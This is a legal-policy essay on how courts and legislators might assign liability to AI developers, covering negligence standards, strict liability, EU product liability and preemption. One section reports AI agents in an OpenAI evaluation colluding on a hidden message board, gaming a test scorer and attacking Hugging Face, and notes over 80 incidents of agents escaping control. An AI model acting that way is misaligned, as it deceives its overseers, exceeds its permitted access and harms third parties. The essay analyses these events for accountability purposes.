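In 1954, John Bolam suffered serious hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy for depression at an English hospital. His doctor hadn't given him a muscle relaxant. Some doctors used relaxants routinely, while others thought the drugs' small risk of death outweighed the benefit. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

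If an English court applied *Bolam* to the AI company, the company would probably win. The 30% of evaluators who accept a fixed list look like a responsible body, and the judge wouldn't have to decide whether they were right.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, added a condition in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). It held that a court may reject professional opinion that doesn't withstand logical analysis. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. In that case, a two-year-old boy in hospital had trouble breathing and suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when nurses called her. The doctor said she wouldn't have inserted a breathing tube even if she had come, and experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. The family lost because the trial judge had found the defence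 expert's view defensible, and the Lords expected courts to reject professional opinion only rarely.

The AI company's experts would now have to explain why resistance to 300 known tricks suggests resistance to unknown ones. They might have data showing that real attackers nearly always copy published tricks, which would be a respectable answer. If they could only reply that most companies test this way, the company should lose. A court applying *Bolitho* therefore asks for much the same justification as a good regulator reviewing a safety case, but it does so after the poisoning has happened.

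The UK Supreme Court narrowed *Bolam* further in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). A doctor hadn't told a pregnant woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors can't rely on professional custom alone to decide which risks to tell a patient about, because patients are entitled to decide which risks to run.

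*Montgomery* is about informed consent, so it doesn't apply directly to an AI release. But its reasoning supports the view that what risk is acceptable should be decided by someone other than the experts who choose the test.

### Two schools of thought

Some American states have a rule that resembles *Bolam* but is stricter about how many supporters a treatment needs. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a surgeon had used a tourniquet to keep blood away from the part of a patient's leg he was operating on, and the patient later had nerve damage. Experts disagreed about the tourniquet. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a doctor isn't liable for choosing a treatment supported by "a considerable number of recognized and respected professionals". The doctor has to prove this support. The court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told the jury to consider the supporters' quality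 but not their number.

The court didn't say how many supporters are enough. A company whose method is supported by 30% of evaluators would have a good chance, and it wouldn't have to pass *Bolitho*'s separate test of logic. Once the jury accepts that both schools are respectable, it isn't supposed to choose between them.

The English and Pennsylvania rules can lead to different results for a new method. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), an English court accepted 11 specialist spinal surgeons, out of more than 1,000 orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons, as a responsible body. A developer whose new test had the backing of a dozen leading specialists might therefore be liable in Pennsylvania but not in England. The Pennsylvania rule protects better against fringe science, but it gives a cautious company a reason to keep using an old test after its own researchers have found a better one.

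### When a whole industry is careless

Courts treat an industry's custom as evidence of what careful people do, but they decide for themselves whether the custom was careful enough. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned two tugs that lost their coal barges in a gale off the American east coast in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners responsible, writing that a whole calling "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

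American courts have traditionally been more willing to let doctors set their own standard, but the Washington Supreme Court refused to do so in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Eye specialists rarely tested patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 had it. The test was simple, cheap and harmless, so the court held two specialists negligent for not testing a woman under 40 who lost much of her sight.

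Under this approach, the AI company gets little help from its competitors' use of fixed lists, because it knew about human attack teams and could afford one. The court would return to Hand's formula, and if the court gave little weight to the lost sales, it would probably find against the company.

| Rule | What the court asks | Likely result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| *Bolam* alone | Does a responsible body of experts accept the test? | Wins |
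| *Bolam* with *Bolitho* | Can those experts defend it logically? | Loses, unless it can show that real attackers mostly reuse known tricks |
| *Jones v. Chidester* | Do a considerable number of respected experts support it? | Probably wins, if it can prove the 30% |
| *The T.J. Hooper* | Would a careful company have done more, whatever its rivals did? | Probably loses |

*The T.J. Hooper* is less useful when experts also dispute the alternative. In that case, nobody doubted that a radio could receive a weather report. If the victims argued that the company should have trained the model harder against bad behaviour, the company could call experts who think such training may only hide it. A judge has much less basis for requiring an industry to adopt a method that might work than for requiring one that is known to work.

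### Whether AI developers deserve a professional standard

In the United States, which of these rules applies depends partly on whether AI developers count as professionals. Most businesses must take reasonable care as a court defines it, but doctors and lawyers often need to meet only the customary standard of their profession.

Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues in *AI Malpractice* (2024) that a customary standard makes sense when a service is essential, mistakes can do serious harm, and experts can't agree on one right way to work. In such a field, an ordinary reasonableness standard would expose practitioners to liability whenever a jury preferred the other side's expert, and people might stop offering the service. Choi had earlier argued that conventional software development meets these conditions.

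Choi doubts that AI does, at least for now. Society could still manage with less of it, so scaring off some developers would do less damage. He also expects experts to agree more about modern AI techniques than they have about ordinary programming, which would make it easier for courts to define reasonable care. He therefore favours strict liability in the near term, under which even a careful developer pays for the harm it causes. He expects courts to move away from strict liability as AI becomes an ordinary part of life, with a possible role for malpractice rules where experts still can't agree.

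AI has become harder to do without since Choi wrote, which weakens his first reason. His second reason is only partly right so far. Frontier developers build models in similar ways, but they haven't agreed on how to score refusals or how much monitorability to give up. By Choi's reasoning, these disputed choices are the ones that might eventually qualify for the more lenient professional standard.

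That would be a mistake unless courts changed how they count professional opinion. Thousands of hospitals and practices employ doctors, but a handful of companies employ many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. If 400 of 1,000 such experts worked for two companies that use fixed lists, a court might hear that 40% of the profession supports the lists, even though two management teams made the decision and their staff carried it out. Both companies would also benefit from a ruling that fixed lists are good enough. Staff who disagree may not want to testify, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers this autumn.

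Courts have deferred to doctors even though doctors have shared interests too. But a doctor can lose their licence and owes a duty to the patient, who hopes to benefit from the treatment. The poisoning victims had no relationship with the AI company. A better comparison might be a drug maker asking a court to defer to its own chemists on whether its drug is safe.

A court could still use expert opinion if it defined the relevant profession more broadly. Academics, nonprofit evaluators and government institutes have fewer reasons to prefer a cheap test, although some depend on developers for access. The court could count each company as one opinion, however many people it employs, and give the most weight to experts with nothing to gain from the verdict.

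### Leaving the method free and charging for the harm

Strict liability avoids much of the argument over methods because the company pays for injuries its model causes, whichever method it used. The victims still have to prove that the model caused their injuries, but the court doesn't have to decide whether 300 prompts were a reasonable test.

American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. To qualify, an activity must create a serious risk even when people are careful, and it must not be in common use. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems this way. Many people use AI, but very few train frontier models, so courts might accept the argument even though no established line of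 cases supports it.

In the earlier delegation model, strict liability reduces the developer's bias $b$ but not its random error. A company that has to pay for harm loses its reason to prefer a lax test, but it may still mistake a bad test for a good one.

The charge also stops working when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Say a weak method leaves a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, and the company and its insurers could pay $100 billion at most. A better method would halve the risk for $200 million. It would save society an expected $500 million but save the company only

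$$0.0005\times \$100\text{bn}=\$50\text{m}$$

in damages, so the company has no financial reason to switch. In the worst case there may be no courts or claimants left, and the expected bill is zero.

Weil proposes charging for the uncovered risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller accidents that reveal the same weakness. In this example, the expected harm beyond what the company could pay is $0.001\times\$900$ billion, or $900 million. If the weak method also has a 5% chance of causing a minor accident, a court could add $900m / 0.05 = $18 billion to the damages for that accident. If the better method also halves the risk of minor accidents, it would now save the company about $500 million, so the company would pay the $200 million for it. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that more money is available to compensate victims.

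This is ingenious, but it brings the dispute over methods back into court. To arrive at $18 billion, a judge or jury needs an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which the experts can't agree on. The company might also find a way to prevent minor accidents without reducing the chance of a catastrophe. Weil wants awards to reflect how closely the two risks are correlated, but nobody has that number either. The U.S. Supreme Court also wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the actual damages will be constitutional. If the minor accident did $10 million of harm, Weil's award would be 1,800 times that amount.

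Strict liability is therefore most useful for harms that are common and that developers can afford to pay for, such as fraud or data loss caused by an agent. It gives developers good reasons to find better methods of preventing these harms without anyone telling them which to use, but a regulator can't rely on it to prevent a pandemic.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union is about to introduce something close to strict liability for AI. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs products already on sale.

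A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury, damage to property, and loss of data that they don't use for work. The poisoning victims could sue, and if the company's model was defective, the poisoner's part in the crime wouldn't by itself reduce the company's liability. A company couldn't sue under the directive over an AI agent's attack on its servers.

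Proving a defect inside a frontier model would be nearly impossible for most victims, so the directive helps them with presumptions. A court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose evidence the court has ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

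The second presumption could connect liability with the AI Act. If the company's 300 prompts fell short of the Act's state-of-the-art requirement for evaluations, the victims could argue that the company had broken a mandatory safety requirement. Courts haven't yet decided whether the state-of-the-art requirement counts as a mandatory safety requirement.

Developers will probably rely on the development-risk defence. It protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Developers often control a model through updates long after release, so showing that nobody could have found the defect at release may not be enough. Member states may also disallow the defence.

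Disagreement among experts hurts a developer under this defence, though it helps one under *Bolam*. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), which concerned the same defence in the 1985 directive, Advocate General Tesauro, adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, thought that even a single expert's warning could make a risk foreseeable. The court held that the most advanced knowledge counts, whatever the industry's usual practice, provided it was accessible. Tesauro's example of inaccessible knowledge was research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. Doubts about fixed lists of prompts are much easier to find. So a company that could escape a negligence claim because 30% of experts supported its test might fail with this defence because the other 70% had warned about it.

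An English court went further in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a case under the same 1985 rules. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when no test could detect the virus in a particular bag of blood. The court rejected the defence because doctors knew that some blood carried the infection. If other courts take the same view, an AI developer that knows its models sometimes hide bad behaviour couldn't excuse itself by showing that nobody could have detected the behaviour in a particular model.

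### The evaluation that attacked Hugging Face

The most important American case so far concerns harm that a developer's evaluation caused while it was running. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on a hacking test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

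The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but a court can't use it to decide whether OpenAI was careful enough, because the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the inquiry to one week.

OpenAI's choice of evaluation contributed to the attack. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company says it ran the models with weaker safeguards than those on its public products, to find out what the models could do. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI concluded that the agents' persistence with seemingly impossible tasks was one of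 the main causes.

### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes claims under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with the rights of a whole community. It doesn't include a negligence claim. Neither the unfair competition claim nor the nuisance claim depends on the penalties in SB 53.

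The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an insecure environment, monitored them poorly, and deliberately left out protections that its public models have. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that not all of the incidents were cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

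The complaint about missing protections should be read carefully, because evaluators have a good reason to weaken a model's refusals during a capability test. But this doesn't justify weakening the barriers around the test or the monitoring of it. If anything, both should be stronger when the model lacks its usual restraints. A court can find that OpenAI contained the test badly without ruling against an evaluation method that many experts support.

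The court may not need to assess methods to decide the fraud part of the case. If OpenAI told the public that it tested its models under constant oversight and it didn't, the statement was misleading whatever experts think of the oversight. In the nuisance claim, however, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, and weighing the two is much like applying Hand's formula.

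What OpenAI knew, and when, will matter for both. The company admits that an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but writes that the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp the significance. That is a weak excuse, because the law generally treats what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company. The state alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI wrote in August that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. According to KQED, Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion by itself.

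The attack's direct damage seems to have been modest. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its customer datasets. OpenAI has stressed that its own customers' data was unaffected, but that does not address the harm to Hugging Face's customers. The state's nuisance claim therefore depends heavily on the harm a future attack might cause. The number of other incidents strengthens the claim, as does OpenAI's own description of the attack as a "warning shot".

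### OpenAI's answer and the industry's custom

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has found (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

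The first part of this answer resembles the tug owners' defence in *The T.J. Hooper*. It has some factual basis, because Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Evaluators such as METR have testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is the custom, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless. But a court that followed Hand would still ask whether better monitoring was available. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, which would make it hard to argue that nobody knew of anything better.

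The safeguards OpenAI has added since July are harder to use as evidence against it. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of earlier fault, because companies might otherwise put off making repairs.

The state wants $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI defendants for every violation, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders to end it. California courts have no single way of counting violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted every Californian who received a misleading statement, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion.

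The orders could matter more than damages, which leave a company free to choose its methods. A judge who orders OpenAI to monitor its tests properly will eventually have to say what "properly" means. The judge would then be writing a prescriptive rule for one company, without a regulator's staff and based on evidence from two opposing sides. Ordering OpenAI to meet a stated objective, such as detecting any escape within an hour, and having an independent evaluator check that it can would be safer.

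A separate case could put the whole industry's practices before the same court. On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies over agents that had acted outside human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction against all of them. An order binding all five developers would prevent any of them from losing customers to a less careful rival in the group, but if the judge chose a poor safeguard, all five would have to use it.

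## Whether regulatory acceptance should protect a developer from liability

A developer whose accepted method fails may argue in court that the regulator's acceptance should end the case. American carmakers and medical device companies have made similar arguments for decades, sometimes successfully. They usually rely on preemption, the rule that federal law nullifies conflicting state law that would otherwise apply (Barney, 2005). Injury suits arise mostly under state law, so a successful preemption defense defeats the victim's claim however careless the company was.

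### How carmakers came to choose their own restraints

In 1967 the U.S. Department of Transportation required seat belts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. The department then turned to "passive" restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part. These were airbags and automatic belts attached to the door that close around the occupant. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted about 60 official notices in which the government imposed, changed, dropped or revived the passive-restraint requirement.

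Carmakers' choices twice undermined the federal passive-restraint requirement. For cars built between August 1973 and August 1975, they could install passive restraints or use ordinary belts with an interlock that stopped the car from starting until people buckled up. Most preferred the interlock for the coming model year, but drivers hated it, and Congress banned rules that relied on it. In 1977 the Department of Transportation issued a new rule that let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts. It expected airbags in 60% of new cars and estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

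By 1981, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and most of the belts would be detachable. The department had originally approved only non-detachable belts. It accepted detachable ones at a manufacturer's request, after assurances that they would be just as safe.

The department's car safety agency then dropped the rule, because it no longer expected much benefit from a requirement that would cost about $1 billion. It lost in *State Farm* because it hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. White wrote that the failure of one permitted technology, by itself, justified only disallowing that technology. If nearly every developer tested its model's refusals with a fixed list of prompts, an AI regulator could apply the same logic and stop accepting such a list on its own, while keeping the duty to test.

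In 1984 the department issued another rule, which required makers to put passive restraints in 10% of their 1987 models and in more cars each year after that. Makers could use airbags, automatic belts or something new. The department deliberately left them this choice because, according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, buyers who disliked one device could choose a car with the other, and widespread use of both was "the only way to develop definitive data" on which worked better. In 1991 Congress ended the choice by requiring airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

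### Geier and Williamson

In 1992 Alexis Geier was seriously injured when she drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, D.C. She was wearing her seat belt, and she sued Honda for not installing an airbag. The U.S. Supreme Court barred the suit by five votes to four in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000). The majority reasoned that a state duty to install airbags would have required them in every similar car, which would have defeated the U.S. Department of Transportation's plan to introduce a mix of safety devices gradually. The federal car safety statute expressly preserved common-law claims against manufacturers that met federal standards, but the majority held that this clause did not protect suits that would obstruct a federal rule's objectives. LexPlug's *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co. Case Brief* treats this limit as the rule of the case.

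*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) involved a later version of the same standard, which required lap-and-shoulder belts beside the doors but let manufacturers install either those or lap belts in the inner seats. Thanh Williamson died in a crash while sitting in a minivan's rear aisle seat, which had only a lap belt. This time the U.S. Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. The department had left the choice open mainly because it thought shoulder belts in those seats weren't worth their cost, and it had no particular wish for a mix of belt types. If a judgement about cost were enough to bar suits, nearly every federal minimum would also become a maximum.

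So a company can't claim protection just because the regulator allowed its method. It has to show that the regulator wanted companies to have the choice, and that a suit would undermine the regulator's reasons for giving it to them. Current AI laws mostly resemble the rule in *Williamson*. California left evaluation methods to developers because experts disagree and the technology changes quickly. A negligence suit over the poisoning in the earlier example wouldn't undermine those reasons.

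An AI regulator could create a situation more like *Geier*. Suppose it asked five developers to each try a different monitoring method for a year so that it could compare the methods. If a jury punished one developer for using its assigned method, other companies would be reluctant to join the next trial. But if developers were shielded from liability, the people injured under the worst method would bear the losses from an experiment that benefits everyone else. The regulator should arrange compensation for them before the trial starts.

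### Full review and quick clearance of medical devices

Before a risky new medical device can be sold, the FDA normally reviews the maker's evidence that it is safe and effective. When the Supreme Court considered the process, this review took an average of 1,200 hours. The FDA can clear other devices if they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and that review took about 20 hours.

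In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a woman sue over the design of her pacemaker, which had failed and left her needing emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through a faster review, which compared it with an older device without deciding that either design was safe. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. The FDA had approved the catheter after a full review, and the Court barred claims that would have required the maker to do anything different from what the FDA required. Patients can still sue a maker that broke the FDA's rules.

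The two cases suggest that legal protection should grow with the depth of the regulator's own review. A jury adds little if an agency has already weighed the same alternatives with the same evidence, but it adds a great deal if nobody has. Justice Scalia also wrote in *Riegel* that a jury sees the person a device injured but not the patients it helped, while the FDA has to consider both.

American law doesn't follow this principle consistently. The FDA reviews new drugs at least as thoroughly as risky devices, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court let a patient sue over an approved drug's warning label, partly because the company could have strengthened the warning without prior permission. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court barred similar suits against makers of generic drugs, which undergo a lighter review but must copy the original's label. Those rulings depended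 on whether the company had been free to do better. Frontier developers nearly always are, since no current law stops them from adding a test or a safeguard. They therefore have a weaker claim to protection than a company that has to use an approved design.

A long review can also miss the important question. The FAA spent years certifying the 737 MAX without understanding its flight-control software, and German supervisors approved bank models that proved far too optimistic. A better principle would protect a developer only on the question the regulator examined, and only if there was a reliable way to answer it.

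| What the regulator did | What it has established | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Received a published safety framework | The developer has a plan | None |
| Received an audit of compliance with that framework | The developer followed its plan | None on whether the plan was adequate |
| Reviewed a safety case and the main alternatives | The choice was reasonable on the evidence filed | A presumption of care on the points reviewed |
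| Validated the method and approved it for a stated use | The method works well enough for that use | Strong protection for that use only |

Few disputed alignment methods could reach the bottom row today. A regulator might do 1,200 hours of work and still not know whether training had removed a model's bad behaviour or hidden it. This kind of protection also limits a developer's freedom. A device maker needs the FDA's permission to make changes that affect an approved device's safety. AI developers update their models often, and each important update would need a new review.

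### California's certification defence

California's SB 813 began as a bill to protect developers, and the law firm Pillsbury called its main provision a "certification shield". The attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A developer whose model was certified when it caused harm would have had a defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except one based on intentional misconduct.

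The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the defence for certified models as near-total immunity. It also covered companies that deployed them. In one of the committee's examples, a company notices serious problems in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and a pedestrian dies. The family could not have sued either the company or the developer. Companies deploying certified models would also have had a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might turn an innocent mistake into intentional misconduct.

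The committee also expected certifiers to compete for business by lowering their standards. The attorney general could reject an inadequate certification plan but couldn't modify it, and the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. The protection was far too strong given the depth of the state's own review, because officials would have reviewed the certifier's plan but not the developer's model or method.

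Supporters of the bill included a group of academics and civil society experts, who thought independent specialists could update standards faster than a government agency. That is a reason to use outside certifiers, but it doesn't explain why a certificate should defeat an injured person's claim. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the bill, pointed out that a company could already show a court that it had met a good standard.

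In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. Victims could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This would probably have protected developers very little when experts disagreed about a method. If 70% of qualified evaluators rejected the 300-prompt test, for example, victims would need only one of them to testify against it.

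The presumption had also disappeared by July, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) analysed a version of the bill that contained no such protection. Governor Newsom signed the law in September. According to the text in GovBuddy, an audit to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm.

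Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the exact meaning of this clause unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause could also hurt the developer, because it covers the fact that an audit took place, whatever the auditor found. In most cases the clause probably changes little, because American courts already tend to accept compliance with a safety standard as evidence of care but not as proof of it.

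The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI, objected in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) that the law doesn't specify who identifies a standard or how a court should know whether it applies. The alliance feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits defensively, and it asked legislators to provide that the lack of an audit can't by itself establish negligence. The request is reasonable while audits are voluntary and qualified auditors are scarce.

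### The Illinois bill

A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 would have given developers much more protection while requiring much less of them. Under SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the model with a summary of its test results.

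The protocol had to include only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, and no official had to judge whether they were adequate. The company with 300 recorded prompts could have described its test, run it, published the result and escaped liability for negligence. The FDA's 20-hour comparison was more demanding, and it didn't protect the pacemaker's maker from liability.

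A developer could also have met the bill's conditions with a similar protocol and an agreement to give a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation. The agency didn't have to reach a favourable conclusion. Another clause accepted compliance with a similar law in another state, so a developer that followed California's SB 53 might have gained immunity in Illinois that California didn't offer.

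The bill's threshold makes the effect on incentives worse. If a developer's carelessness enabled a chemical attack, and each serious injury cost it $5 million in damages, the developer could owe $495 million for 99 victims but nothing for 100. A company usually has the most reason to prevent the largest harms, but this bill would have removed the threat of damages for those harms.

OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes this as a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. The bill stalled when the Senate returned it to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted its separate law on frameworks and audits. Only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, according to Greenberg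 Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The lack of a private right to enforce the statute does not by itself make developers immune to ordinary negligence suits.

### What SB 53 preserves, and what Congress could remove

California's SB 53 expressly keeps other liability in place. Under section 5 of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the act's duties are "cumulative" with those under other law, and the act doesn't limit any existing right or remedy. A developer can therefore follow its safety framework exactly and still lose a negligence case because the framework was poor.

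Victims might also have a stronger case if a developer broke its own framework. California courts can presume negligence when a defendant violates a safety statute and causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. If a developer promised two weeks of human testing and skipped it, victims could argue that it violated SB 53 and should be presumed negligent. The developer could reply that the statute addresses incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so it wasn't meant to prevent a poisoning that injures 30. No court seems to have ruled on this yet. If the victims' argument succeeds, developers will have another reason to keep their promises vague.

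Section 5 also provides that SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and a state can't stop Congress from preempting injury suits brought under state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a national AI law that would displace conflicting state laws. A company can have a good argument for replacing fifty sets of AI statutes with one without having a good argument for ending negligence suits.

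A few words in a federal law can decide whether it blocks only state regulation or injury suits as well. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court read a ban on additional state "requirements" to include duties that courts impose through injury suits. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), which concerned a boat engine without a propeller guard, it held that a ban on a state "law or regulation" did not include those duties. Congress could therefore end many suits against AI developers with a clause that doesn't mention lawsuits.

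A federal bill could also provide a better basis for limited protection than the Illinois proposal did. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the California Assembly committee, the draft would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year to assess whether their frameworks are adequate and whether the developers follow them. A federal centre would review the results. If the centre examined a particular method closely, a presumption of care might be justified for that method.

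Legislators who want to preserve injury suits should write more than a general clause preserving common-law claims, because Geier lost despite such a clause. They could add that letting developers choose a method sets only a minimum standard and isn't meant to protect whichever method they choose. Any exception for a planned experiment should name the experiment and provide for the people it injures.

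### What protection would buy, and what it would cost

A good safety case records the evidence against the chosen method and the objections of the company's own staff. After an accident, the victims' lawyers will read those pages to the jury, so a developer that expects to be sued may leave them blank. Protection from liability would reduce this fear, but lawmakers can encourage candour with a narrower rule. American law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of damages suits, and a similar rule could cover those pages of a safety case. It should cover only the document, so that victims could still use other evidence to prove that the company knew about a flaw.

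Developers also want certainty. Even after a regulator has carefully accepted a 90% catch rate for a monitor, one jury may demand 95% and another may decide that the company should have used a different monitor. Each jury will know that an accident happened, which makes almost any precaution look worthwhile. This complaint is reasonable when a suit concerns a question the regulator examined, but it carries little weight when the regulator only received a document.

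The case for protection is strongest for methods that have passed independent tests but that few companies use. A developer that replaces a familiar test with a better one takes a legal risk, because victims can point out that its competitors still use the old test. Some protection might lead more developers to switch. But it can also keep them on an approved method too long, since being safe from suits while they use it gives them less reason to adopt the next improvement. Giving the protection an expiry date would help with this.

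Full immunity also leaves victims to bear the losses from a mistake they had no part in. A public fund could compensate them, but it wouldn't restore the developer's incentive to be careful unless each developer's contributions reflected its risk.

### Designs between full liability and immunity

Suppose a regulator has accepted a developer's monitoring method. Six months after release, the developer learns that a $1 million repair would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. The repair would prevent $4 million of expected harm, so the developer should make it. The liability rule determines whether the developer has a financial reason to do so. In the table, victims are assumed to win under full liability and to overcome a presumption of care 40% of the time.

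| Liability rule | Damages the repair would save the developer | Does it pay to repair? | What victims get if the developer doesn't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $4 million | Yes | $100 million |
| Immunity | $0 | No | Nothing |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | $1.6 million | Yes | $40 million on average |
| Damages capped at $20 million, with compulsory insurance | $0.8 million | No | $20 million |
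| Protection that lapses on new contrary evidence | $4 million | Yes | $100 million, if they can prove what it knew |

A rebuttable presumption keeps some of the incentive, but its strength depends on what victims must show to rebut it. Victims could have rebutted California's draft presumption with almost any contrary expert opinion. A better version would require victims to show that the regulator lacked important evidence or that its conclusion doesn't withstand logical analysis, a test similar to the one *Bolitho* applies to medical opinion. A court could then correct a bad acceptance without reopening every expert dispute.

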